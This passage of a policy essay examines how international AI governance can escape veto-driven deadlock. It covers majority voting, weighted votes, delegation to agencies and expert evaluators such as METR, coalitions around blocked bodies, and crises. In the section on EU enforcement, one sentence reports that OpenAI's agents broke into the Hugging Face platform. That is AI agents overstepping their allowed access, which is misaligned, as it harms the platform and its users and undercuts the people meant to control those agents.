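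A group that can change its rules does not necessarily improve them, either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU only delayed a law that is still too demanding. Someone who wanted the law's protections could object instead that job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for them. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published just one of the missing standards, so the EU may face the same choice again in 2027.

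The revision also shows that majority voting doesn't always favor safety. A majority postponed a strict rule that, under unanimity, a single government could have defended with a veto. The chapter on general-purpose models, which covers frontier AI, was not delayed and has applied since August 2025, but a future majority could weaken it too.

### Two votes outside AI: ozone and shipping

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

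Suppose 140 developing countries and 50 richer ones take part. Two-thirds of 190 is 127, which the developing countries could reach alone, but they'd also need 26 of the richer ones. Like the Council's thresholds, this stops either group from imposing a rule on the other. (The companies that issue web certificates and those that make browsers vote in separate groups for a similar reason.)

The limits quickly became much stricter. In 1987 the members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. They appear never to have needed a vote, perhaps because the reluctant governments gave way before one was held, as Golub and Ovádek believe they did in the early European Community.

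Other conditions helped the voting rule work, however. Chemical companies had found substitutes, a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The United States, which had a large chemical industry, supported the treaty. Members could also adopt stricter rules at home, so a slow majority could not stop them from acting sooner. Frontier AI models have no obvious substitute, and the largest producer of AI opposes international control.

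Qualified majority voting has worked less well in shipping. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a price on ships' emissions. Sixty-three governments voted for it and 16 against, giving supporters 80% of the votes cast, more than the two-thirds required for adoption in October. The American government then threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The proposal needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49.

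The opponents therefore won a vote rather than using a veto. The result doesn't prove that adoption would have failed, since a government could support the framework and still want more time, but the 49 governments in favor of going ahead were far short of two-thirds.

A year later, most of the states that spoke in a working group still supported the main design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Japan and Singapore led informal talks, but some governments objected even to recognising the summary of those talks. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that there was no vote on the framework and that the IMO had reassigned 4 December 2026, the day reserved for resuming the postponed session, to an ordinary committee meeting.

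The committee did agree on an outline for a new, weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start in 2030. Governments will negotiate the details next April. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for the delay.

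The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote by saying that forcing a result at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines, applying the rules and checking compliance (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is Maggi and Morelli's argument in practice, since a majority can adopt a rule for ships but the governments that lose the vote still inspect ships in their own ports. However, holding out has now won the opponents two delays and a weaker text, so his approach gives them little reason to stop.

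Under the Montreal Protocol, members vote to change numbers in a system they have all joined, whereas on shipping they had to create a new charge. Governments copying the ozone treaty for AI could negotiate the principle once, for instance that somebody outside the lab tests every frontier model. They could then set the length of the tests, or the computing threshold for a frontier model, by a two-thirds vote. This would help keep the rules up to date, but it wouldn't get the United States to sign in the first place.

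### Votes weighted by power

One way to attract the leading countries is to give them more votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank already use weighted votes, and Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* describes a "bewildering variety" of rules across such bodies. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people.

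Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture of governments to run communications satellites, and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The American member started with 61%. Important decisions needed its votes and at least 12.5 percentage points from the others, so the United States could block any important decision but couldn't pass one alone. From 1973, shares depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The model is attractive for AI because the leading country accepted less control as the others caught up.

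The UN panel's estimates for computing power in the largest AI supercomputers give the United States 75%, China 15% and everybody else 10%. If an AI body allocated votes in these proportions and required a two-thirds majority, the United States would decide everything by itself. If the body capped the US vote at 40% and divided the rest in the same ratio as before, China would have 36% and the others 24%. The United States and China together would have 76% and could pass anything. Neither could pass anything with only the others' support, because the United States and all the others would have 64%, and China and all the others 60%.

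A voting threshold that left only two governments with vetoes would be real progress compared with nearly two hundred vetoes. But those two governments find it hardest to agree, and the rules are mainly for their labs. Once the body adopted a binding rule, either government could block changes to it, however outdated it became. A lower threshold would remove both vetoes, but each government would then have to accept that the other might outvote it on a technology both consider vital to their security.

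Everyone else has reason to object too. A chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon endangers people in Nigeria as much as people in California, yet under this scheme Nigeria would have almost no say. When governments designed the IMF in 1944, weaker countries similarly feared that weighted voting would leave them exposed to later changes in policy, according to The Loop. It describes vetoes and the right to leave as the usual safeguards for weak states. But more vetoes would bring back the deadlock that majority voting is meant to end, and easy exit would let members escape the rules.

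A second group, with one vote per country, could give the other countries a say, much as the Montreal Protocol does for developing countries. But it would make agreement harder still, and it might discourage the leading powers from joining. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991, and in 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. Two satellite systems could coexist because a phone call over one did not harm users of the other. Two AI bodies with different safety rules would be more dangerous, since an accident under the weaker rules could also hurt people in countries that follow the stricter ones.

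## Delegation to an agency or an expert body

While a majority rule changes how many members must agree, delegation changes what they must agree about, because they hand some of the work to a body that they don't control case by case. They can delegate four kinds of work, with quite different effects on a joint-decision trap.

| Work handed over | Effect on the trap | What members give up |
|---|---|---|
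| Proposing rules | Helps them find deals they would miss, but every veto remains | Control of the agenda |
| Assessing facts | Stops them bargaining over the evidence, but every veto on action remains | The chance to delay or soften bad news |
| Setting technical detail | An old rule can change without everyone's agreement | A say in details that may matter more than the principle |
| Enforcing rules | None, or it makes an outdated rule do more harm | The freedom to go easy on their own companies |

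A central proposer saves much negotiation, as Scharpf showed, but can't make anyone accept the result. Enforcement helps against a race, but it can backfire in a joint-decision trap. For example, if a rule requires exactly 20 days of testing and nobody can change it, strict inspection makes matters worse.

Only delegating detail removes a veto. Of the five imaginary governments, A wants 10 days of testing and, if there is no rule yet, will accept at most 20. Suppose the treaty lets an agency choose any period from 10 to 30 days, and A thinks each length is equally likely. A then expects 20 days on average, which is no worse for it than having no rule, so it can sign. The other four will sign too, since they prefer any period in that range to none. If models become more dangerous, the agency can require 30 days at once, although A would have vetoed a fixed rule of 30.

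But if A suspects that the agency will always choose 30, A expects to end up twenty days from its ideal and refuses to delegate. The members will therefore give wide powers only to an agency they all believe is fairly neutral.

### Who could block the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves much of the method to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission's AI Office organised the work. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, campaigners and governments, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few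 companies with the most advanced models.

None of those thousand participants had a veto. The member states are represented on the AI Board, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes as an advisory body. Belgium voted against the code on the Board because it thought the copyright protections were too weak, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. The Board and the Commission endorsed the code anyway on 1 August.

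Companies couldn't gain much by wrecking the talks either. Under Article 56 of the Act, if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. It would have had to put them to a committee of national officials, but the voting rules of such committees favour the Commission. A minority of governments can block a law in the Council, but opponents in a committee usually need a qualified majority to stop the Commission for good. In 2023, for example, the Commission renewed its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate after governments failed to reach a qualified majority for or against it.

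About 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). Meta refused, complaining that the code restricts innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic as a signatory but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies, and its refusal didn't release Google from its obligations. This is the main difference from the labs' own conditional promises, under which one lab's refusal can release the others. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller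 fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The Commission used the same method again in 2026 for a code on labelling AI-generated content. The experts' text appeared on 10 June, and by 9 July the Commission and the Board had both found it adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Council and Parliament had taken about seven months to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which was arguably a simpler decision.

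### From voluntary code to fines

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The AI Office does this work for the Commission, and no government can veto a fine on one of its own companies. A fined company can appeal to the EU's courts.

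The office began cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked the developers of the most advanced models additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Its resources look small compared with its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, Parliament's negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, also reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told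 the Commission which office to contact about market supervision. These national offices will have to enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

### The Lamfalussy procedure

European financial regulators had used a similar division of labour for two decades. Around 2000, the EU's laws on securities were out of date and took years to change. A law on company takeovers, for example, failed in July 2001, when Parliament split 273 to 273 after twelve years of work. Earlier that year, a committee under the Belgian banker Alexandre Lamfalussy had proposed splitting the work into four levels. For insider trading, it worked roughly like this:

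1. The Council and Parliament pass a law that bans trading on inside information.
2. The Commission defines the details, such as what counts as inside information, with the approval of a committee of national officials.
3. National regulators agree on how to apply the definition in practice.
4. The Commission checks that governments apply the law and can take them to court.

In the book from EIF's project on decision traps, Zdenek Kudrna calls this a "Lamfalussy exit". Governments still negotiate the principle, but once they have passed it, a single government can't hold up the details. When markets change, the Commission can amend a definition without reopening the whole law.

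Parliament feared losing influence, so under early laws of this kind the Commission's powers lapsed after four years unless Parliament and the Council renewed them. Under the present EU treaties, either institution can revoke such a delegation. The AI Act delegates one of the details most likely to become outdated, the threshold of 10^25 operations above which a model counts as especially risky. The Commission can change this threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so a single government can't block a change.

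The procedure is weakest where a detail is really a political choice. Negotiators who can't agree on how strict a law should be are tempted to write something vague and leave the dispute to the technical committee. The third level was also rather weak because national regulators had no power over one another. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU replaced their committees with three European authorities that can give binding orders in some cases.

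### Scientific reports with and without government approval

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest case in this field of governments delegating the assessment of facts. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly one hundred experts who write it. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in, so no government can remove a sentence it dislikes.

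The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Scientists write the full assessment, which can run to thousands of pages. Delegates from the member governments must then reach consensus on every sentence of the short summary for policymakers. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the full assessment, which should keep false statements out of the summary, but a government can still get a true statement deleted.

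Some evidence suggests that this weakens the text. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly after the April 2014 approval session in Berlin that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of his section of the summary because they would approve only what made no government uncomfortable. Delegates at the same session also removed figures that compared the emissions of groups of countries. But Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final summaries in a 2016 article in *Science Advances* and found that approval sessions made the summaries longer, often by clarifying a point or adding an example. The added length doesn't necessarily make the summaries stronger, but it suggests that governments don't cut everything down to what they can all accept. They seem to interfere most with text about who should pay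 or act.

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that a government can't easily disown a text it has approved. But in October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, and at the climate talks that December the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report.

Experts who control their own text can also publish faster. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete an assessment cycle. Bengio's team published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between because AI was changing so quickly. If every government had needed to approve every line, the updates would probably have been out of date before they appeared. Governments that want to endorse the conclusions could approve a separate statement of how they intend to respond, and leave the evidence to the experts.

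However, these experts depend mostly on published research and on what companies choose to disclose. Somebody else has to look inside the labs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors.

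Anthropic gave METR, a third-party evaluator, fairly generous terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees got company hardware, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to things like customer data and the internal design of the models. METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand that METR remove certain kinds of information and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR can say publicly how much access it actually got.

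On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had shown METR internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR had interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

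Readers can check only part of METR's argument. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything from the study that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

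Anthropic's consent also did not guarantee a favorable review from METR. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

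Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can take away any power it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote before the access began, and METR's published criticism suggests that he underrates its independence. But he is right that Anthropic can take away METR's power. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

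Access matters more than money for an evaluator's independence. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so its finances could probably withstand a dispute with a lab. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that can't do its job without a lab's permission does depend on the lab operationally. Money is also a problem for other evaluators. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for such work because the pooled fund or government money it would prefer doesn't exist.

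Evaluators like METR could nevertheless do the checking that labs in an assurance game need. A rival needs a verdict it can trust, but it doesn't need to see Anthropic's training data, which Anthropic would never show it. If METR had the same access to five labs, it could tell each of them whether the other four were keeping a promise, without revealing how any of them builds its models. But a lab that planned to break the promise could first end METR's access, so the other labs would have to treat any loss of access as a warning sign.

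A legal right of access would solve much of this. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the redacted evidence whether or not the company agreed. The AI Office already has the right to demand information and to test models sold in Europe, but it is short of staff, and METR gives it technical assistance. If the law guaranteed access and outside specialists did much of the testing, regulators could still use METR's expertise without relying on a lab's goodwill.

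### Starved, captured or resented

Governments that are afraid to oppose an agency openly can underfund it instead. One remedy is to fund the agency through fees on the companies it oversees, which the developers of frontier models could easily afford. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget this way. Fees fixed by law are safer than fees negotiated with each company, because a company then can't cut the agency's income in response to an unwelcome finding.

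Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is harder to prevent. The people who understand frontier models best work for the labs, used to work for them or may want to. The US Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar shortage of expertise and let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Having several competing evaluators would reduce the risk of capture, as long as labs can't choose the most lenient one.

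The legitimacy objection is that experts have no special right to decide how much risk is worth taking. Testers can estimate the chance that another 30 days of tests would find a dangerous flaw, but politicians should decide whether that chance justifies keeping a useful medical model from patients for a month. This is a good objection to delegating every decision, but a weaker one if the agency settles only details, within limits set by elected governments that can take its powers back. The easier it is for member governments to take those powers back, though, the more carefully the agency will avoid offending them.

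Members must also agree to set up the agency. In a joint-decision trap, a government that benefits from the existing rule has no reason to create a body that could change it. The EU avoided this problem because it already had the Commission, which set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. No comparable global body exists, so governments would have to agree on a treaty. This would be easier now than later, because there are hardly any binding international rules for a reluctant government to defend.

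### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their proposed agency would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies use the most powerful models.

The IAEA avoids one part of the trap because its 35-member board can decide most matters by a simple majority. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding, and either could have blocked it if the board had needed consensus. But the board has few ways to make a state comply. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. After the vote, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and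 within a month of the vote Iran had suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

The board can't update every rule by voting either. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement with much stronger inspection rights, but it applies only in countries that accept it, and Brazil and Argentina refused it for decades. This is better than a joint-decision trap, because their refusal didn't stop more than a hundred other countries from accepting. But the governments with the most to hide can keep the old rules, and an AI agency built the same way would have the same gap. Its founders could avoid this by having members agree in advance to let the board tighten inspections within stated limits.

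The comparison is weakest on whom the agency would inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few other countries to have nuclear weapons, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would be of little use on those terms, since the leading powers have most of the dangerous models. They would have to let foreign inspectors into their companies, which the United States is unlikely to accept while it rejects global governance of AI.

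## Going around a blocked body: smaller groups, unilateral action and crisis

Qualified majority voting and delegation both require members to change how their body decides, and a member that wants to keep its veto can block that change. The other members can instead act outside the body or wait for a crisis to change the objector's mind.

### Smaller groups and the Wassenaar Arrangement

On 21 November 2026, a conference on conventional weapons in Geneva failed to open treaty talks on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference works by consensus, so the other governments settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

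Governments that want a treaty could write one without Russia, as they did for landmines. Talks under the same weapons convention failed to produce a landmine ban in 1996, so more than 120 governments signed a separate treaty the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and five of Russia's neighbours have left since 2025.

Export controls are a closer precedent for AI because they cover the chips it runs on. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 governments keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Each government decides under its own law whether a company may export a listed item. The arrangement is informal rather than a treaty, and its members decide by consensus, according to the Elcano Royal Institute (2024). Adding a technology can take up to three years even in normal times, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus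 One Strategy*.

Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings (EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes the work as effectively stalled). The others couldn't expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for this and any decision to create one would need Russia's consent. But nothing stopped them from controlling more than the common list required. In 2024, one member after another did so:

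| Date in 2024 | Country | New national controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced chips |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, chips, 3D printing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced chips |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum computing, chips |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, 3D printing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
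| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, chips, electron microscopes |

CSIS also lists Spain, Australia, Finland and Norway as tightening their rules between August and October.

The United States gave other countries a reason to match its export controls by offering them easier access to American technology. Its September rules let American companies export certain items without applying for a licence each time, but only to countries with comparable controls. Fortnam (2024), in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*, calls this exception novel. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

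The EU had a further problem because goods move freely inside it. If France controlled quantum computers and a neighbour didn't, an exporter could ship one through the neighbour. In May 2024, EU ministers agreed to work on putting into EU law the controls that Russia was blocking from formal adoption under the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The Commission added such items to the common EU list in September 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, and matching British rules followed on 16 December.

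The members got around the veto, but a uniform European list took more than three years. In the meantime, small companies complained about conflicting national rules. The group also has gaps. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. European governments were also wary of measures aimed openly at China. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (July 2026), Chen and Tozzi were still urging the United States to rally its partners.

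The full Wassenaar group still has some use. The EU's September 2026 update included decisions Wassenaar's members took in 2025 and extra commitments EU governments accepted within the arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

This worked as well as it did because the willing members included the main suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch participation matters more than that of many countries without such a company. Frontier AI coordination similarly needs the United States. A group without the United States could still copy the American exception and offer its members a reward, which the Paris Call does not. For example, it could let any model that has passed an outside test in one member country onto the market in all of them.

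### Apple and the web certificates

Even a small group has to agree, but one powerful member can sometimes act alone. Apple did this in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that sets rules for web certificates. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real site. Companies called issuers supply certificates, and browsers decide which issuers to trust.

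In 2019, certificates could last up to 825 days. Google, with Apple's support, proposed cutting this to 398. An issuer could reuse a check of who owned a web address for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. Issuers and browser makers vote separately in the CA/Browser Forum, and the proposal needed support from two-thirds of the issuers. The browser makers and other users of certificates voted 7–0 in favour, but the proposal failed because only 11 issuers voted for it, with 20 against and 2 abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

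Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained the issuer Entrust's no vote by arguing that nobody had provided a full security analysis. He also cited a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of the customers who replied were opposed. Most of them replaced certificates by hand and would have had to do it twice as often.

Five months later, Apple told the Forum that it would enforce the limit anyway. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that Apple felt it needed to protect its users. Its software would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September 2020 that was valid for more than 398 days.

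Apple's browser, Safari, had only about 18% of the market, but the security researcher Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, judged that this was enough to make sites give up two-year certificates. A shop with 1,000 online customers a day would lose 180 of them by keeping a two-year certificate to avoid one extra renewal. A site normally shows every visitor the same certificate, so that certificate has to meet the strictest browser's rules.

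The other browser makers followed. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020) that she would have preferred an agreement in the Forum, but that "the ball is already rolling". Google added the limit to the code behind Chrome in June, according to *On public TLS certificates lifetime* (2020). In July the Forum voted to add the browser makers' own requirements to the joint rules. This time the issuers voted 15 to 4 in favour, with 1 abstention, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC31* (2020).

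In January 2025, Apple proposed reducing the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, a much larger proportional cut than the one rejected in 2019. In April the issuers voted 25–0 in favour, with 5 abstentions, and the browser makers voted 4–0, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Of the issuers that had voted no in 2019, six now voted yes and three abstained. Perhaps automatic renewal had become common enough that they no longer minded. They also knew by then that the browser makers could impose a limit without them, so a no vote would have gained them little. The *Cassis* ruling had similarly changed European governments' minds about common product standards by making failure to agree less comfortable.

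The burden fell mostly on people who had no vote, such as the website owners in DigiCert's survey. Most security specialists supported the measure Apple imposed, but Apple could have used the same power to impose a rule that mainly helped itself.

### Who could play Apple's part in AI

An AI company would follow one powerful actor's rule if it needed something from that actor and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe how few companies supply the essentials. Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power.

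Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to labs that don't allow outside testing. But it can't take back the chips it has already sold, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia also earns more when labs race to buy chips, so refusing would go against its own interest.

A cloud provider has more lasting control, because it can cut off a customer at any time. The trouble is that Google builds frontier models itself, and Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in companies that do. If Microsoft cut off a lab that competes with OpenAI, few people would believe that safety was the only reason. (A provider that acts alone does at least avoid the ban on agreements in section 1 of the Sherman Act, though other competition rules still apply to dominant companies.)

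A large market seems a better candidate. The EU has the legal power to keep a model out and doesn't need anybody's consent to use it. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues write that the "Brussels Effect", in which the rest of the world adopts European rules, hasn't appeared in AI. One reason may be that a lab can treat markets differently, such as by releasing a model in America in March and in Europe in June, while a website can't easily use one certificate for Safari and another for other browsers. A European rule would affect users elsewhere mainly when compliance changes the model itself, for example if testers find a flaw and the lab fixes it in every version.

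That leaves the American government, which showed in the dispute over British testing that labs will follow even an informal request. But it used this power to delay foreign testers, and it opposes strict regulation.

Any of these actors would also find compliance harder to check than Apple does. A browser can calculate a certificate's lifetime from two dates in it, but nobody can tell from a model's files whether it is safe. A cloud provider could check only whether an approved evaluator had signed a report, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the evaluators.

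### Moving the decision to a larger body

European governments failed for decades to agree on accounting rules. The choice of rules could turn a profit into a loss, as it did for the carmaker Daimler-Benz, which for 1993 reported a profit of about 0.6 billion marks under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones. Kudrna and Muller use this stalemate to explain what they call "global exit", in which the European Commission's strategy was "harmonizing globally to harmonize internally".

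The EU adopted accounting standards from a private international board in London instead of choosing one member's rules or writing new ones. A 2002 law made them compulsory for the group accounts of listed companies from 2005. Kudrna and Muller give three reasons why this kind of exit can work. Global rules bring benefits outside Europe, such as easier access to foreign investors. They also seem more legitimate than another member's rules. And a commitment to the rest of the world is harder to undo, so the Commission could later defend the common rules against governments that wanted their old powers back.

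Governments gave up control over the standard when they adopted it. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European governments wanted the board to relax a rule that made banks report some of their losses at once. The EU could have exempted its banks from the rule, and under that threat the board changed it within days, without its usual public consultation. Governments therefore kept some influence, but to use it they had to threaten to break up the standard they had adopted.

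This exit is less promising for AI. The EU could leave its own deadlock because a larger body was working on the same problem. If the world's governments are deadlocked, they have no larger body to turn to, but they can still move a question to a technical one. One such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has American and Chinese members. No single country can block an ISO draft, because it is approved if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

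ISO and its sister body for electrical standards already have a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how a company should organise its work on risks, but does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be before the company must hold it back. Experts who took up that question would probably face the same disagreements that divide their governments. Cihon and colleagues' warning about forum shopping also applies, since a government can send a question to a technical committee precisely because nobody there has the authority to answer it.

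### How a crisis weakens a veto

Scharpf thought that an outside shock could break a joint-decision trap. The five imaginary governments show how. They have a rule of 20 days of testing, and A, which wants 10, vetoes every increase. Suppose a model helps someone shut down hospitals in all five countries, and each government now wants 50 more days than before. A's ideal rises to 60, so it will accept up to

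2 × 60 − 20 = 100 days.

The other four will accept at least as much, so the members can adopt any period from 20 to 100 days. Decisions still require unanimity, but for now nobody wants to veto a stricter rule.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that this may be the only way to get rapid progress on global AI governance. The United States and China put national advantage first, they argue, and better summits won't change that. A crisis would "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and hand authority for a while to officials or experts who can act quickly. They stress that they don't want a crisis, only preparation for one. Most of their evidence comes from earlier disasters in other fields:

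| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding nuclear safety conventions |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20, a forum of financial regulators | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A new British cyber security centre, but no international body in charge | Very little, beyond clearer norms against attacking hospitals |
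| COVID-19 | A weakened World Health Organization | Mostly separate national responses |

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but no international institution had the job of doing the same globally.

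The four researchers conclude that a crisis speeds up the use of existing institutions but rarely creates new ones. The financial crisis also hit all the major economies at once, its causes were fairly clear, and central banks had the authority to act. During the pandemic, governments argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, in separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the emergency. An American-led plan to phase down refrigerant gases called HFCs had been ready for years before governments adopted it under the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The researchers also propose a formal crisis role for the AI safety institutes, emergency contacts between governments, and agreed methods for shutting down a model.

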